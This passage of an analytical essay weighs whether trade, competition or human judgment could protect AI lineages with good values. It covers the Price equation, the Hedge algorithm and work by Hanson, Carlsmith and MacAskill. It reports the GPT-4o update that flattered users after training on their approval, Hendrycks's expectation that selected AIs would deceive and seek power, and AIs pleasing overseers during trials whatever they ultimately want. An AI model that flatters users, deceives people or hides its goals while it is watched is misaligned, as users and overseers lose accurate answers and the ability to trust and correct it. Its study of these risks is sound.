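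Ord acknowledges that moral trade in general has a similar limit, since it guarantees an improvement only according to the views of the people who trade. He thinks trade is unlikely to make things worse according to the correct moral view, because human moral views probably cluster near it. This argument is weaker for AI lineages, whose aims may be much stranger than ours.

### When the parties have little to trade

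If lineages have linear values and no shared good, the only bargain left is a hybrid that satisfies several of them at once. Forethought imagines one party who wants a galaxy full of pleasure and another who wants a galaxy full of freedom. If they find a society that is almost ideal by both standards, each gets nearly full value from two galaxies instead of one, which is only a twofold gain. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was close to ideal for a hundred value systems, which is hard to imagine.

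Similar values can make bargaining harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. They have little to offer each other, but either could trade profitably with someone who mainly cares about the environment. A world of lineages with slightly different religions might therefore gain less from trade than a world with fewer lineages that care about unrelated things.

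*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) offers some evidence on whether people would make such trades. It reports a survey of about 4,300 Americans, taken before the 2024 presidential election, about deals in which opponents on party politics or abortion both redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to the idea, though people with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was whether the other side would be honest. Advanced AI might ease that worry, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make ironclad contracts possible. But as Ord notes, Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and a contract can't settle that.

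Pelc also distinguishes moral trade from ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that other people prefer raspberries, but someone with moral convictions would be best off if everyone shared them. If this is true of AI lineages, they will trade only as long as that is easier than converting or replacing one another.

### Threats

In an ordinary trade, either party can refuse and be no worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast this with a case in which Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

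Even rare threats could outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose that 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats, and that each unit used for threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit put to good use does good. The total value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe. The imbalance could arise because suffering matters more than happiness, or because terrible things take fewer resources to create than wonderful ones.

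Good lineages may be especially vulnerable to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Ord describes a milder version, in which a man who thinks animals have no moral value starts eating meat hoping that someone will pay him to stop.

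A legal system that banned threats would help, and its courts would only have to distinguish threats from offers, not rank anyone's values. But MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all parties would accept such a system or that it would last. The wrong decision procedure could also prevent useful trades, for example if a majority banned something it had no use for but a minority valued highly.

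### Diminishing returns

The examples so far assume that the good lineage has linear values. If the correct values have diminishing returns instead, the hedge without a judge does much better. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, a good lineage with a tenth of the resources achieves 32% of what it could achieve with all of them. Even before any trade, that is better than the 10% expected from a lineage chosen at random or the 20% expected from the earlier one-in-five favourite.

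If the returns to extra resources diminish sharply enough, a small share can be almost as good as the whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if people can prevent destructive threats, trade and compromise fail to produce a mostly great future only when the correct view is linear. They recommend giving at least a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. Someone who is unsure whether value is linear therefore has a reason to protect small shares, even with no hope that a competent judge will later pick the best values.

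Diminishing returns in the other lineages also help, because they make those lineages easygoers. But this may not last, since extremely rich people will have satisfied every desire that can be satisfied and may turn to whatever desires remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who wants more shrines to their own image. An easygoer today could become a rival later, so the good lineage might get better terms by bargaining early.

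Easygoers don't automatically spend their surplus well, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires worldwide give away about 6% of the income their wealth could earn. Forethought notes that people today seem to devote a fixed fraction of their spending to moral causes, however much good an extra dollar would do. If lineages behaved like this, making shared goods cheaper would not lead them to spend more.

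Spreading resources among many parties can reduce spending on shared goods if the parties don't coordinate. Suppose the world has 100 units and each party wants 1 unit for itself before it gives anything to shared goods. A single ruler would leave 99 units for shared goods, ten parties would leave 90, and a hundred would leave nothing.

### Champions and superreflectors

Forethought also expects diversity to improve the powerholders' values. Ten or a hundred powerholders can challenge one another as equals, whereas a dictator may hear only from flatterers. A powerholder with a rare value system might use AI to work out its most plausible version and persuade the others that they have overlooked something important. Some powerholders might also be "superreflectors", who would have their AIs make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses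 that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would do this, so most of the benefit would arrive by the time there were 10,000 powerholders.

Judging is still necessary here, because a champion achieves nothing unless other powerholders can recognize a good argument. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) summarizes a draft paper by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that relies on the same ability. They value people who develop unusual moral visions because society might eventually recognize a few of these visions as real advances, even though most will be mistaken.

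If one good lineage and nine rivals hold equal shares, and the good lineage persuades three rivals, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.4. But if bad arguments are just as persuasive as good ones, each of the ten lineages is equally likely to gain the three converts, and the expected value remains 0.1. Persuasion helps on average only if better arguments are more persuasive, just as the earlier formula gave a gain only if r was above zero. A superreflector has an even harder task because it must pick the real insights out of millions of candidates, many of which will only look like insights.

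When powerholders judge arguments for themselves, each can act on the ones it accepts using its own resources. This is an advantage over a central judge, who might have to take resources from unwilling owners.

### How much of the hedge survives

If nobody can recognize good arguments, good lineages have only their own share and whatever they can gain by trade. If there are many lineages of equal size, of which a fraction p are good and a fraction q have other linear values, the good ones begin with a fraction p of the resources and end with p/(p + q) of the distant galaxies. Trade therefore multiplies their share by 1/(p + q). The share grows tenfold if a tenth of all lineages have linear values, doubles if half do, and doesn't grow if all do.

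MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. With that multiplier of ten, good lineages that held 1% of resources would end up with about 10% of the possible value, before any losses to threats. A perfect judge with the power to move everything could secure nearly all of it.

MacAskill gives a similar estimate for the future as a whole. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate of its expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%. Trade accounts for only part of that figure, which also includes futures in which most people come to agree on the right values. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also say that a near-best future is very unlikely by default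 and that people will have to try hard to bring it about.

The part of the hedge that needs no judge might be worth about a tenth of the best possible future to someone with linear values, and much less if good lineages are very rare. It could be worth most of the best possible future to someone whose values have steeply diminishing returns. In both cases, good lineages must still have their share when the bargaining begins, because a lineage that has lost everything to faster-growing competitors has nothing to trade.

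## The view that competition does the judging

A good lineage would not need protection from faster-growing competitors if its values helped it to grow. On this view, nobody has to identify the best lineage or trade on its behalf, because it gains resources by competing. Supporters of this view usually point out that competition between organisms, firms and cultures produced the people who are now concerned about values.

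### Hanson's hope for AI capitalism

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted MacAskill's long reflection, comes to this view from a worry about human culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that cultural evolution needs enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with changes in the environment and with culture's own drift. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarizes why he thinks it no longer keeps up. Evolution between species does more for adaptation than evolution within them, and he thinks the same is true of cultures. But the world has far fewer cultures than it did two centuries or so ago, and less famine and war to select among them. Cultures still change, mostly from within. In *Fear Change*, Hanson attributes much of this change to activists, and sees no reason why the activists who win should be the ones whose ideas help the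 whole culture last.

AI could bring selection back. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson observes that most people oppose letting capitalism control more of human life but seem more willing to let it control the world of AIs. Firms would presumably copy the AIs whose habits earned money and drop the others, and he thinks this pressure could be strong enough to end cultural drift. Hanson would like us to regard AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic" because either attitude could prevent this. People who loved AIs too much might shield them from the market, and people who hated them too much might require every AI to follow human culture.

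For the most part he treats adaptiveness as the goal, and he does not claim here that the fittest AI cultures would be good by our present standards. One of his remedies for human culture is for people to value adaptation more, perhaps with the help of markets that estimate the future success of small groups and reward leaders when the estimate rises. He also has a more modest reason to care about adaptiveness. He expects a civilization with a badly adapted culture to fall, and a fallen civilization can't preserve anything.

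The modest reason doesn't justify choosing by competition. A lineage only has to be fit enough to survive, and many lineages with very different values might be. It doesn't follow that the fittest should get everything.

Hanson comes closer to a claim about goodness in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, where he argues that AIs are our descendants. He says developers are giving them a taste for love, laughter, art, democracy and liberty, and that AIs that help to build new AIs will tend to pass these on. If he is right, some good values could last a long time, but through inheritance rather than competition, which might still work against them. He also argues that natural selection produces instincts to favour our descendants, even very different ones. This may explain why people love their children, but it doesn't show that whatever replaces us is worth having.

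A commenter on the post about drift asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The commenter also points out that "adaptive" has several meanings. A culture can be good at spreading itself or at helping its members have children, and an AI can be good at making money for its owner. These can conflict, as in rich capitalist societies with low birth rates.

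### How competition might produce kindness

Beren's argument is more useful for the diversity hedge because it concerns values that people already recognize. In a December 2025 keynote at a San Diego workshop, he addressed the fear that competition among trillions of AIs would eliminate everything that doesn't help them win. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* is the best-known statement of this fear.

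Beren's first reply is that harsh competition doesn't make everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are a great many species. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, where a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and its advantage shrinks.

A small example shows how this could protect a good lineage. Suppose the good lineage grows 10% a period, while a bad lineage grows 25% when it is very rare and 5% when it holds nearly all resources, with growth falling steadily in between. The bad lineage's share rises until it reaches three quarters. Both lineages then grow at 10%, so the shares stop changing. The good lineage keeps a quarter of all resources, which it can use or trade, without anyone having stepped in to protect it.

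Beren then argues that human values came from competition. A group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. He thinks anger and envy evolved to protect cooperation by making people punish those who break agreements or become too powerful. Cultures turned these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice. In his account, liberalism is a later cultural invention that let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

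He expects competing AIs to develop similar values only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need opportunities for mutual gain, ways of preventing deception, memory of how others behaved, and enough communication to make agreements. Their computing power must also be limited, because he regards moral rules as shortcuts for agents that can't calculate the consequences of every act.

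To illustrate the last condition, suppose an agent can gain 5 units by cheating a partner, but will lose 10 units of future trade if anyone finds out. Cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. Humans are bad at estimating such chances, so a person who refuses to cheat may do better than one who tries to estimate them each time. A very capable AI could make the calculation correctly every time, so it would have no use for a rule against cheating and would cooperate when it gained more by doing so.

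Beren lists several other ways AIs might differ from us. The gaps in power between them could be enormous, although he notes that the strongest AI might still be weaker than all the others combined. AIs might read one another's minds so well that deception becomes impossible, and then the human values that exist to prevent deception might disappear, which he thinks could be good. They might merge instead of trading, so it would no longer be clear who the separate agents were. They might pursue single goals over very long periods. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other than two people who want many things at different times.

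Several commenters on Beren's talk think he expects too much of competition. Some deny that any natural force systematically produces goodness, and would rely on neither competition nor the freedom that comes from its absence. His argument survives the weaker objection that competition doesn't produce good values in general, because it could still produce them under some conditions. But then someone has to show that those conditions hold for AIs.

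Other commenters point out that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. People of similar power have learned to treat one another fairly well, but they have treated other animals much worse. Companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be worthless. Another objection is that someone who cooperates for the benefits will stop when the benefits end, whereas a real friend values the friendship itself. If friendship is what makes the future good, selection has to preserve that motive as well as the cooperative behaviour.

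### The Price equation

Whether competition improves values depends on whether lineages with better values tend to grow faster. George Price, an American population geneticist, expressed this relationship as a covariance in 1970. His equation applies to anything that varies and grows at different rates, including AI lineages.

Let v be a lineage's value per unit of resources and w its growth factor, which is 1.1 for a lineage that grows 10% in a period. Averages are weighted by the lineages' shares of resources, and w̄ is the average growth factor. The equation is then

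change in average value = Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(w × Δv)/w̄.

The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(w, v) is the covariance of growth and value. It is positive if better lineages tend to grow faster, negative if they tend to grow more slowly, and zero if growth and value have no linear relation. The second term is the effect of changes within lineages. Δv is the change in a lineage's value, and E denotes the average.

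Suppose that lineage A has a value of 1 and grows 10% a period, while lineage B has a value of 0 and grows 20%. They start with equal shares and their values don't change, so the second term is zero. The average value is 0.5, the average growth factor is 1.15, and the covariance is

½ × (1.1 × 1) + ½ × (1.2 × 0) − 1.15 × 0.5 = −0.025.

Dividing by 1.15 gives a fall of about 0.022, so A's share drops from 50% to 47.8% in the first period. A holds 29.5% of all resources after 10 periods and 1.3% after 50.

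A's resources have still grown more than a hundredfold in those 50 periods. If resources were unlimited, a person with linear values might not mind that B's had grown even more. A's loss of share matters when the two compete for something finite, such as the galaxies within reach.

The covariance also equals the correlation between growth and value multiplied by their standard deviations. This correlation is r in the earlier model of a judge, with growth as the judge's score.

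If we substitute growth for value, the covariance becomes the variance of growth, which can't be negative. In the example, average growth rises from 15% to 15.2% in the first period while average value falls. Competition therefore works very well as a way of judging for anyone who values adaptiveness for its own sake, as Hanson mostly seems to do. Anyone who values something else needs a separate argument that what they value helps lineages grow.

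Even a positive covariance can be temporary. Suppose three lineages start with equal shares. C has a value of 1 and grows 15% a period, D has a value of 0 and grows 5%, and E has a value of 0.2 and grows 20%.

| Periods | C's share | D's share | E's share | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 34% | 14% | 52% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.1% | 89% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0% | 99% | 0.21 |

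For the first ten periods or so, competition seems to work, because D, the worst lineage, quickly falls behind. Once D is gone, C and E compete, and the better of the two loses. Someone who studied only the early periods would conclude that competition favours good values. The success of liberal societies over the last two centuries could be similarly limited evidence, because it shows only that they beat the rivals they happened to have.

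Cultural drift belongs in the equation's second term. Hanson complains that changes within human cultures now outweigh selection between them. AI lineages can also change from within. If a developer revised A's constitution to please customers and A lost 1% of its value each period, its value would fall to about 0.61 after 50 periods, in addition to the loss of nearly all its share.

### The Hedge algorithm

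The computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the Hedge algorithm in 1997 for repeatedly dividing a stake among several options without knowing which will do best. The method resembles natural selection, and it shares its name with the diversity hedge by coincidence.

The algorithm gives all options the same weight at first. In each round, every option suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies its weight by β raised to the power of that loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so larger losses reduce an option's weight more. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and divides the next stake in proportion to them.

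Freund and Schapire proved that, with a suitable β, the total loss over T rounds with N options exceeds that of the best single option by at most

√(2T × ln N) + ln N.

For ten options and a thousand rounds, the limit is about 70, or 0.07 per round. With a thousand options it is about 124, which is less than double for a hundred times as many options. The result holds however the losses arise, and nobody has to know in advance which option is best. This seems to be what someone unsure about values would want.

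Competition carries out the same calculation as the algorithm. In each period, it multiplies every lineage's share by that lineage's growth factor, then rescales the shares so they sum to 100%. If A has a loss of 1, B has a loss of 0, and β is 1.1/1.2, the algorithm produces exactly the shares in the earlier example, with A at 1.3% after 50 rounds. If the losses instead measure how much value each lineage lacks, A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1, and A ends with 98.7%.

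Hedge's guarantee covers only the losses that the algorithm receives. When those losses are based on growth, the population grows nearly as fast as its fastest lineage, but the guarantee doesn't extend to any other kind of value. With Hedge, nobody has to predict the winner, but someone or something still has to supply a signal that reflects what we care about.

### Does goodness have to lose?

Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, argued that competitive success could be a disastrously wrong signal of value. He described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In one of them, uploaded human minds hand more and more of their mental work to efficient specialized programs, until there may be no conscious minds left. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only possible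 remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits help a being multiply.

In the two-lineage example, such a policy could be a tax. If a government took a little over 8.3% of B's resources each period and used none of them to help B grow, A would grow slightly faster than B. But the government would have to know which lineage was B, so the policy would still need a judge. The tax would also have to apply everywhere, because a branch of B outside the government's reach would keep growing at 20%.

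Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to modern AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He reasoned that AI systems vary, that new ones resemble those they are based on, and that some spread more than others, so natural selection will act on them. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure would adopt the AIs that gave them an advantage, and he expected some of these to deceive people and seek power. He thought cooperation might not help humans much, because mechanisms such as reciprocity require having something to offer in return. He recommended giving AIs better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

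More recent work separates two problems that Hendrycks's argument can conflate. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes competition that harms all the competitors from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. An arms race is an example of the first. Both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to agree, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. The second problem is harder because the winners don't want to stop.

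The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy its rivals use. If the assumption is true, good values are no disadvantage. A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. In the Price equation, a lineage's growth would then be unrelated to its value, so the selection term would be zero on average. Competition would neither select the best lineage nor destroy it, and how useful the hedge is would depend only on shares and trade.

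Carlsmith suspects that the assumption is false in important ways. A good agent may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and may have fragile humans to protect. Other agents may save resources by not caring whether their successors share their values, or save time by never asking whether their strategy is wrong. Most of these differences would make good lineages grow more slowly. He worries most about what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer would consider this wasteful, because it could have turned the galaxy into paperclips.

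A small advantage matters only if it has time to accumulate. If locusts and good agents start with equal shares and the locusts' resources grow by an extra 1% a period relative to the good agents', the good agents hold 27% of the total after 100 periods but only 0.7% after 500. Expansion might reach a natural limit long before then. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would let good agents keep whatever they settled first, but he doesn't share their confidence.

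A future full of locusts might also be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to win, and they would keep learning and inventing. If every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, that future would contain a great deal of consciousness. Constant competition might also produce a changing variety of strategies instead of endless copies of one thing. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, though he is more doubtful that pleasure, beauty or concern for the weak would survive. He concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, but admits that a government strong enough to impose them could become a tyranny or end all growth and experiment.

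He also says that competitiveness may not be a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and sometimes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In such cases the winner depends on the opponent and the surroundings, so winning would be poor evidence even of general fitness.

### Patience and unintended benefits

Good values may also have some advantages. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that patient people will gradually come to own most of the world's wealth. Most people prefer to consume now, while someone who wants to help others, including people in the distant future, has more reason to save. Altruists might also choose to have more children. Free choices about saving and families could therefore favour altruism even if nobody sets out to promote it.

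The effect could be large but slow. Suppose capital earns 5% a year, patient people reinvest 90% of their returns, and everyone else reinvests half. The patient group's wealth then grows 4.5% a year, and everyone else's grows 2.5%. If the patient group starts with 1% of all wealth, it has about 6.5% after a century and more than 99% after five centuries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this is enough. If the most important decisions come soon and cannot be reversed, patient people won't have time to gain control. Patience is also compatible with many goals, including selfish ones and mistaken ideologies, and the correct view might even place less weight on the future. This is a particular problem with AI lineages, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could save as patiently as any altruist. Selection for patience improves average values only to the extent that patient lineages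 also have better values.

A good future might come about even if nobody aims at it. Flight evolved several times without any animal intending it, because flying helped animals survive and reproduce. Adam Smith made a similar point about the butcher and the baker, who feed us because they want to earn a living. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such things happen, but they think it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the future to hit a narrow target without anyone aiming at it, unless something connected what people wanted with what was good.

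Competition may lead to good outcomes because some good things are useful for almost any purpose. Whatever AI lineages want, most of them will acquire knowledge, build complex systems and satisfy some of their own preferences. If these things are good in themselves, competition will produce a fair amount of good. But a lineage that wants knowledge only as a tool will stop acquiring it when it has enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well read is useful. Bob will own some books, but far fewer than Alice.

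Self-interest could provide another connection if everyone who had the best experiences recognized them as good and wanted more. But the best experiences might be open only to minds very unlike ours, and no one would create such minds out of self-interest. Competitors might also find it profitable to create digital servants with poor lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect unintended benefits to make the future better, but not to bring it close to the best one possible. They say that even if nearly everybody had the right values, several things could prevent a near-best outcome, including evolutionary forces deciding the future without any deliberate choice.

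### Grading competition by the values it gave us

Beren's main evidence is that competition has already produced kindness and liberalism. But we judge these to be good by standards that came from the same history.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem for moral progress in general. Modern people unsurprisingly think values have improved, since they are comparing earlier values with their own. If China had gone through the Industrial Revolution first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. People in those worlds would probably also believe that values had improved. The winners' approval is no evidence that competition selects for good values if they would approve either way.

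This doesn't show that our values are wrong, since every standard has some origin and a person can only start from the values they have. A fairer test is to ask where competition has done badly by those same values. Factory farming is an obvious case, and MacAskill and Moorhouse include it among the ways the world may have become morally worse. It didn't exist in 1900, and it now kills tens of billions of animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many groups of people won better treatment by protesting and organizing, which chickens cannot do. Developers could similarly design digital minds that never complain. This record fits Beren's condition of roughly equal power, because those who cannot join a coalition do not benefit from its rules.

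Even if competition favoured liberal values in the past, it may not continue to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal societies may have prospered because their values suited an industrial economy, but an economy that no longer needs human labour could reward different values.

In an essay on Hanson's criticism of people who fear AI, Carlsmith examines the idea that we should accept our descendants' values because we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix ours. He replies that our gladness is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered with theirs. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If Aristotle could have learned why slavery is wrong and come to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake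 by his own standards.

Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he argues that values changed mainly through competition, chance and economic growth rather than reasoning. On his account, the ancient Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants in the same way. If the best lineage is the one we would endorse on reflection, Hanson comes close to admitting that competition will not find it.

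Carlsmith thinks Hanson may exaggerate how horrified the Greeks would be. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs' values will resemble ours because AIs will be trained to fit into the human economy. But he agrees that there is something uncomfortable about wanting to control the values of everyone who comes later. Rejecting competition as a judge doesn't remove that discomfort, since any deliberate judge would have to exercise some of the same control.

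### What competition selects today

There is some evidence about what competition favours now, though none of it concerns independent AI lineages. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models how people's habits of using AI spread. In the model, some people use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group, and people tend to copy the AI habits of those who do better than them.

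In the model, AI reduces the average error people make when they learn but also makes their results more alike. Substitution has both effects more strongly. The loss of variety matters because a group advances when a few members happen to surpass their teacher, and this becomes rarer as results become more alike.

An example with invented starting values shows the conflict. Suppose a thousand people learn from a teacher. Their most common result is 5 units below the teacher's skill, with a spread of 1 on the model's scale. In one of the researchers' settings, complementary use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cuts both by 50%. The results below use the model's bell-like distribution, which has a long upper tail.

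| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the teacher | Best of 1,000 learners, compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The average person does best by using AI as a substitute, so this habit spreads. But the best learner in each generation teaches the next, so a group that uses AI as a complement advances more than twice as fast. In the researchers' simulation with these reductions, the complement group overtook the substitute group after 18 generations.

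When everyone could copy everyone else, only the habit of substitution survived. Zhong and colleagues then divided the population into three groups whose members mostly copied one another. In one simulation, people had an 85% chance of copying within their group, and complementary use eventually spread to all three groups. In another 100 runs with different settings, it did so only when the chance was above about 90%. With weaker boundaries, substitution spread into the other groups before their long-term advantage could appear.

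This supports part of Hanson's argument, because selection between groups can favour a habit that selection between individuals eliminates. It also suggests that the outcome of competition among AI lineages will depend on who competes with whom. A market where every customer can switch models at once resembles the population without boundaries. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organizations and diversity among models, but they acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. Their model also measures success by skill, so we can't use it to determine whether selection between groups would favour good values.

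OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a real example of selection by users. The update made the model excessively flattering and too ready to endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, small-scale trials had suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

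User approval was a misleading score here. People rate an answer highly when it helps them and also when it flatters them, so training on approval can increase both helpfulness and flattery. The correction came from people who looked at the model's behaviour, decided it was bad, and had the power to withdraw the model. Public complaints helped, so not all users wanted flattery.

In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The restored model was not the version withdrawn in April, and people also wanted it for other reasons, such as work that depended on it. Still, users' fondness for the model helped it regain its place, and a lineage could acquire that kind of fitness without having good values. The advantage lasted only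 about six months, because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

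## Whether humans could tell which lineage is best

The users who wanted GPT-4o back liked the way it talked to them. Judging whether a lineage has good values requires other evidence, some of which may be impossible to get in advance.

### What there is to observe

People can judge an idea by experiment, relying on the result of a test, or by discernment, considering whether things make sense and fit together. An engineer with a new bridge design can build a scale model and load it until it breaks. A mathematician often senses that an idea is sound long before anyone has proved it, and that sense improves with practice.

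Experiments can reveal some of a lineage's values. People can check its factual claims later and count the false ones. They can see whether it keeps promises that have come to conflict with its interests, and how it treats those who cannot reward or punish it, such as animals or weaker AI systems. Ten years of such records would be good evidence about its honesty and kindness in ordinary conditions.

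No experiment can show what a lineage would do with a thousand galaxies. In any trial small enough to be safe, the lineage still depends on people, so it has a reason to please them whatever it ultimately wants.

Values that look alike today may also diverge when resources are abundant. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the view that a life goes well if it is full of pleasure with the view that it goes well if the person gets what they want. Both views favour curing diseases, because good health helps with either. But with far more resources, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become uniform bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy. Two lineages with these views could behave identically for decades before that difference showed. Someone with an accurate description of both futures would still need discernment to decide which was better.

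### The case for human judges

The most ambitious plan for improving human judgment is MacAskill's long reflection, in which people would debate for centuries before making any irreversible choice. AI lineages could keep operating with limited resources during the debate, so people would also learn from experiment. The plan involves what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, in a passage Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. People would have to lock in some institutions and ideas, presumably including free speech, to prevent a thorough lock-in of values.

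History gives some reason to think humans could tell which lineage is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who end up doubtful, accept that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the status of women have improved over the last few hundred years. They also cite World Values Survey findings that people in industrializing societies tend to move away from traditional values, and later towards values of self-expression. Most non-democracies now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two centuries ago.

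AI advisers could speed this up. Two people who argue about legalizing euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen if it were legal. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that a person would admit once someone pointed them out. Good advice could remove both kinds of disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each starting from a different place and equivalent to millions of years of thought. They think it very likely that AI will become better at ethical reasoning than any human.

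### Whether reflection brings people together

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless doubt that most people would arrive at the same view. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they will end up far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason they agree now.

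A simple model shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose two people start with the same view, and each step of reflection moves each of them one unit in a random direction. After n steps the typical distance between them is √(2n), which is 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose good arguments also close 1% of each person's remaining distance from the correct view at every step. The typical distance between them then levels off at about 10 units.

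Given a long reflection, the "weak force" that MacAskill described to Patel might be enough to bring people to agreement if it draws them all toward the same view. Otherwise, more reflection will move them further apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to reach different views if there is no moral truth. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently. Nothing would make them choose the same experiences from the vast range of possible ones, most of which nobody has ever had.

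MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is more likely if there is a moral truth, but that the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. People might accept it and not act on it. If accepting it would force them to act, they might prefer not to find out. The best lineage could therefore look alien even to a judge who had reasoned well.

People may also have little interest in what they would conclude after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over strangers. Most people would buy the present anyway. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. A better argument might also not help if it takes too long to follow.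 Explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have been hard, even if he would have cared about it after enough study.

Past moral agreement may not have come from reflection. Liberal values may have spread through historical accident or economic advantage, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to outside pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US federal government put heavy pressure on it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who compared only the opinions before and after would see moral convergence and might attribute it to argument, even though the change began with coercion.

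These doubts help explain why MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of at most 5–10% of what it could be. The figure is a considered guess, and he would put it higher if he expected most people to recognize the best values and act on them.

Hanson is more sceptical that expert deliberation changed people's values in the past. If it rarely did, then abolition and women's rights are not evidence that deliberation works, and the historical case for human judges loses most of its support. He also suspects that many people who want to regulate competition between values believe they already know which values are best. But his argument is mainly about what makes views spread. A small group could judge the lineages accurately even if it persuaded nobody else, and Hanson grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

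### Advisers with values of their own

AI advice removes errors only if it is accurate, and an adviser from one of the lineages has values that could distort its advice. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models' values affect their answers to factual questions. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The researchers then switched which side benefited the good cause and compared the answers.

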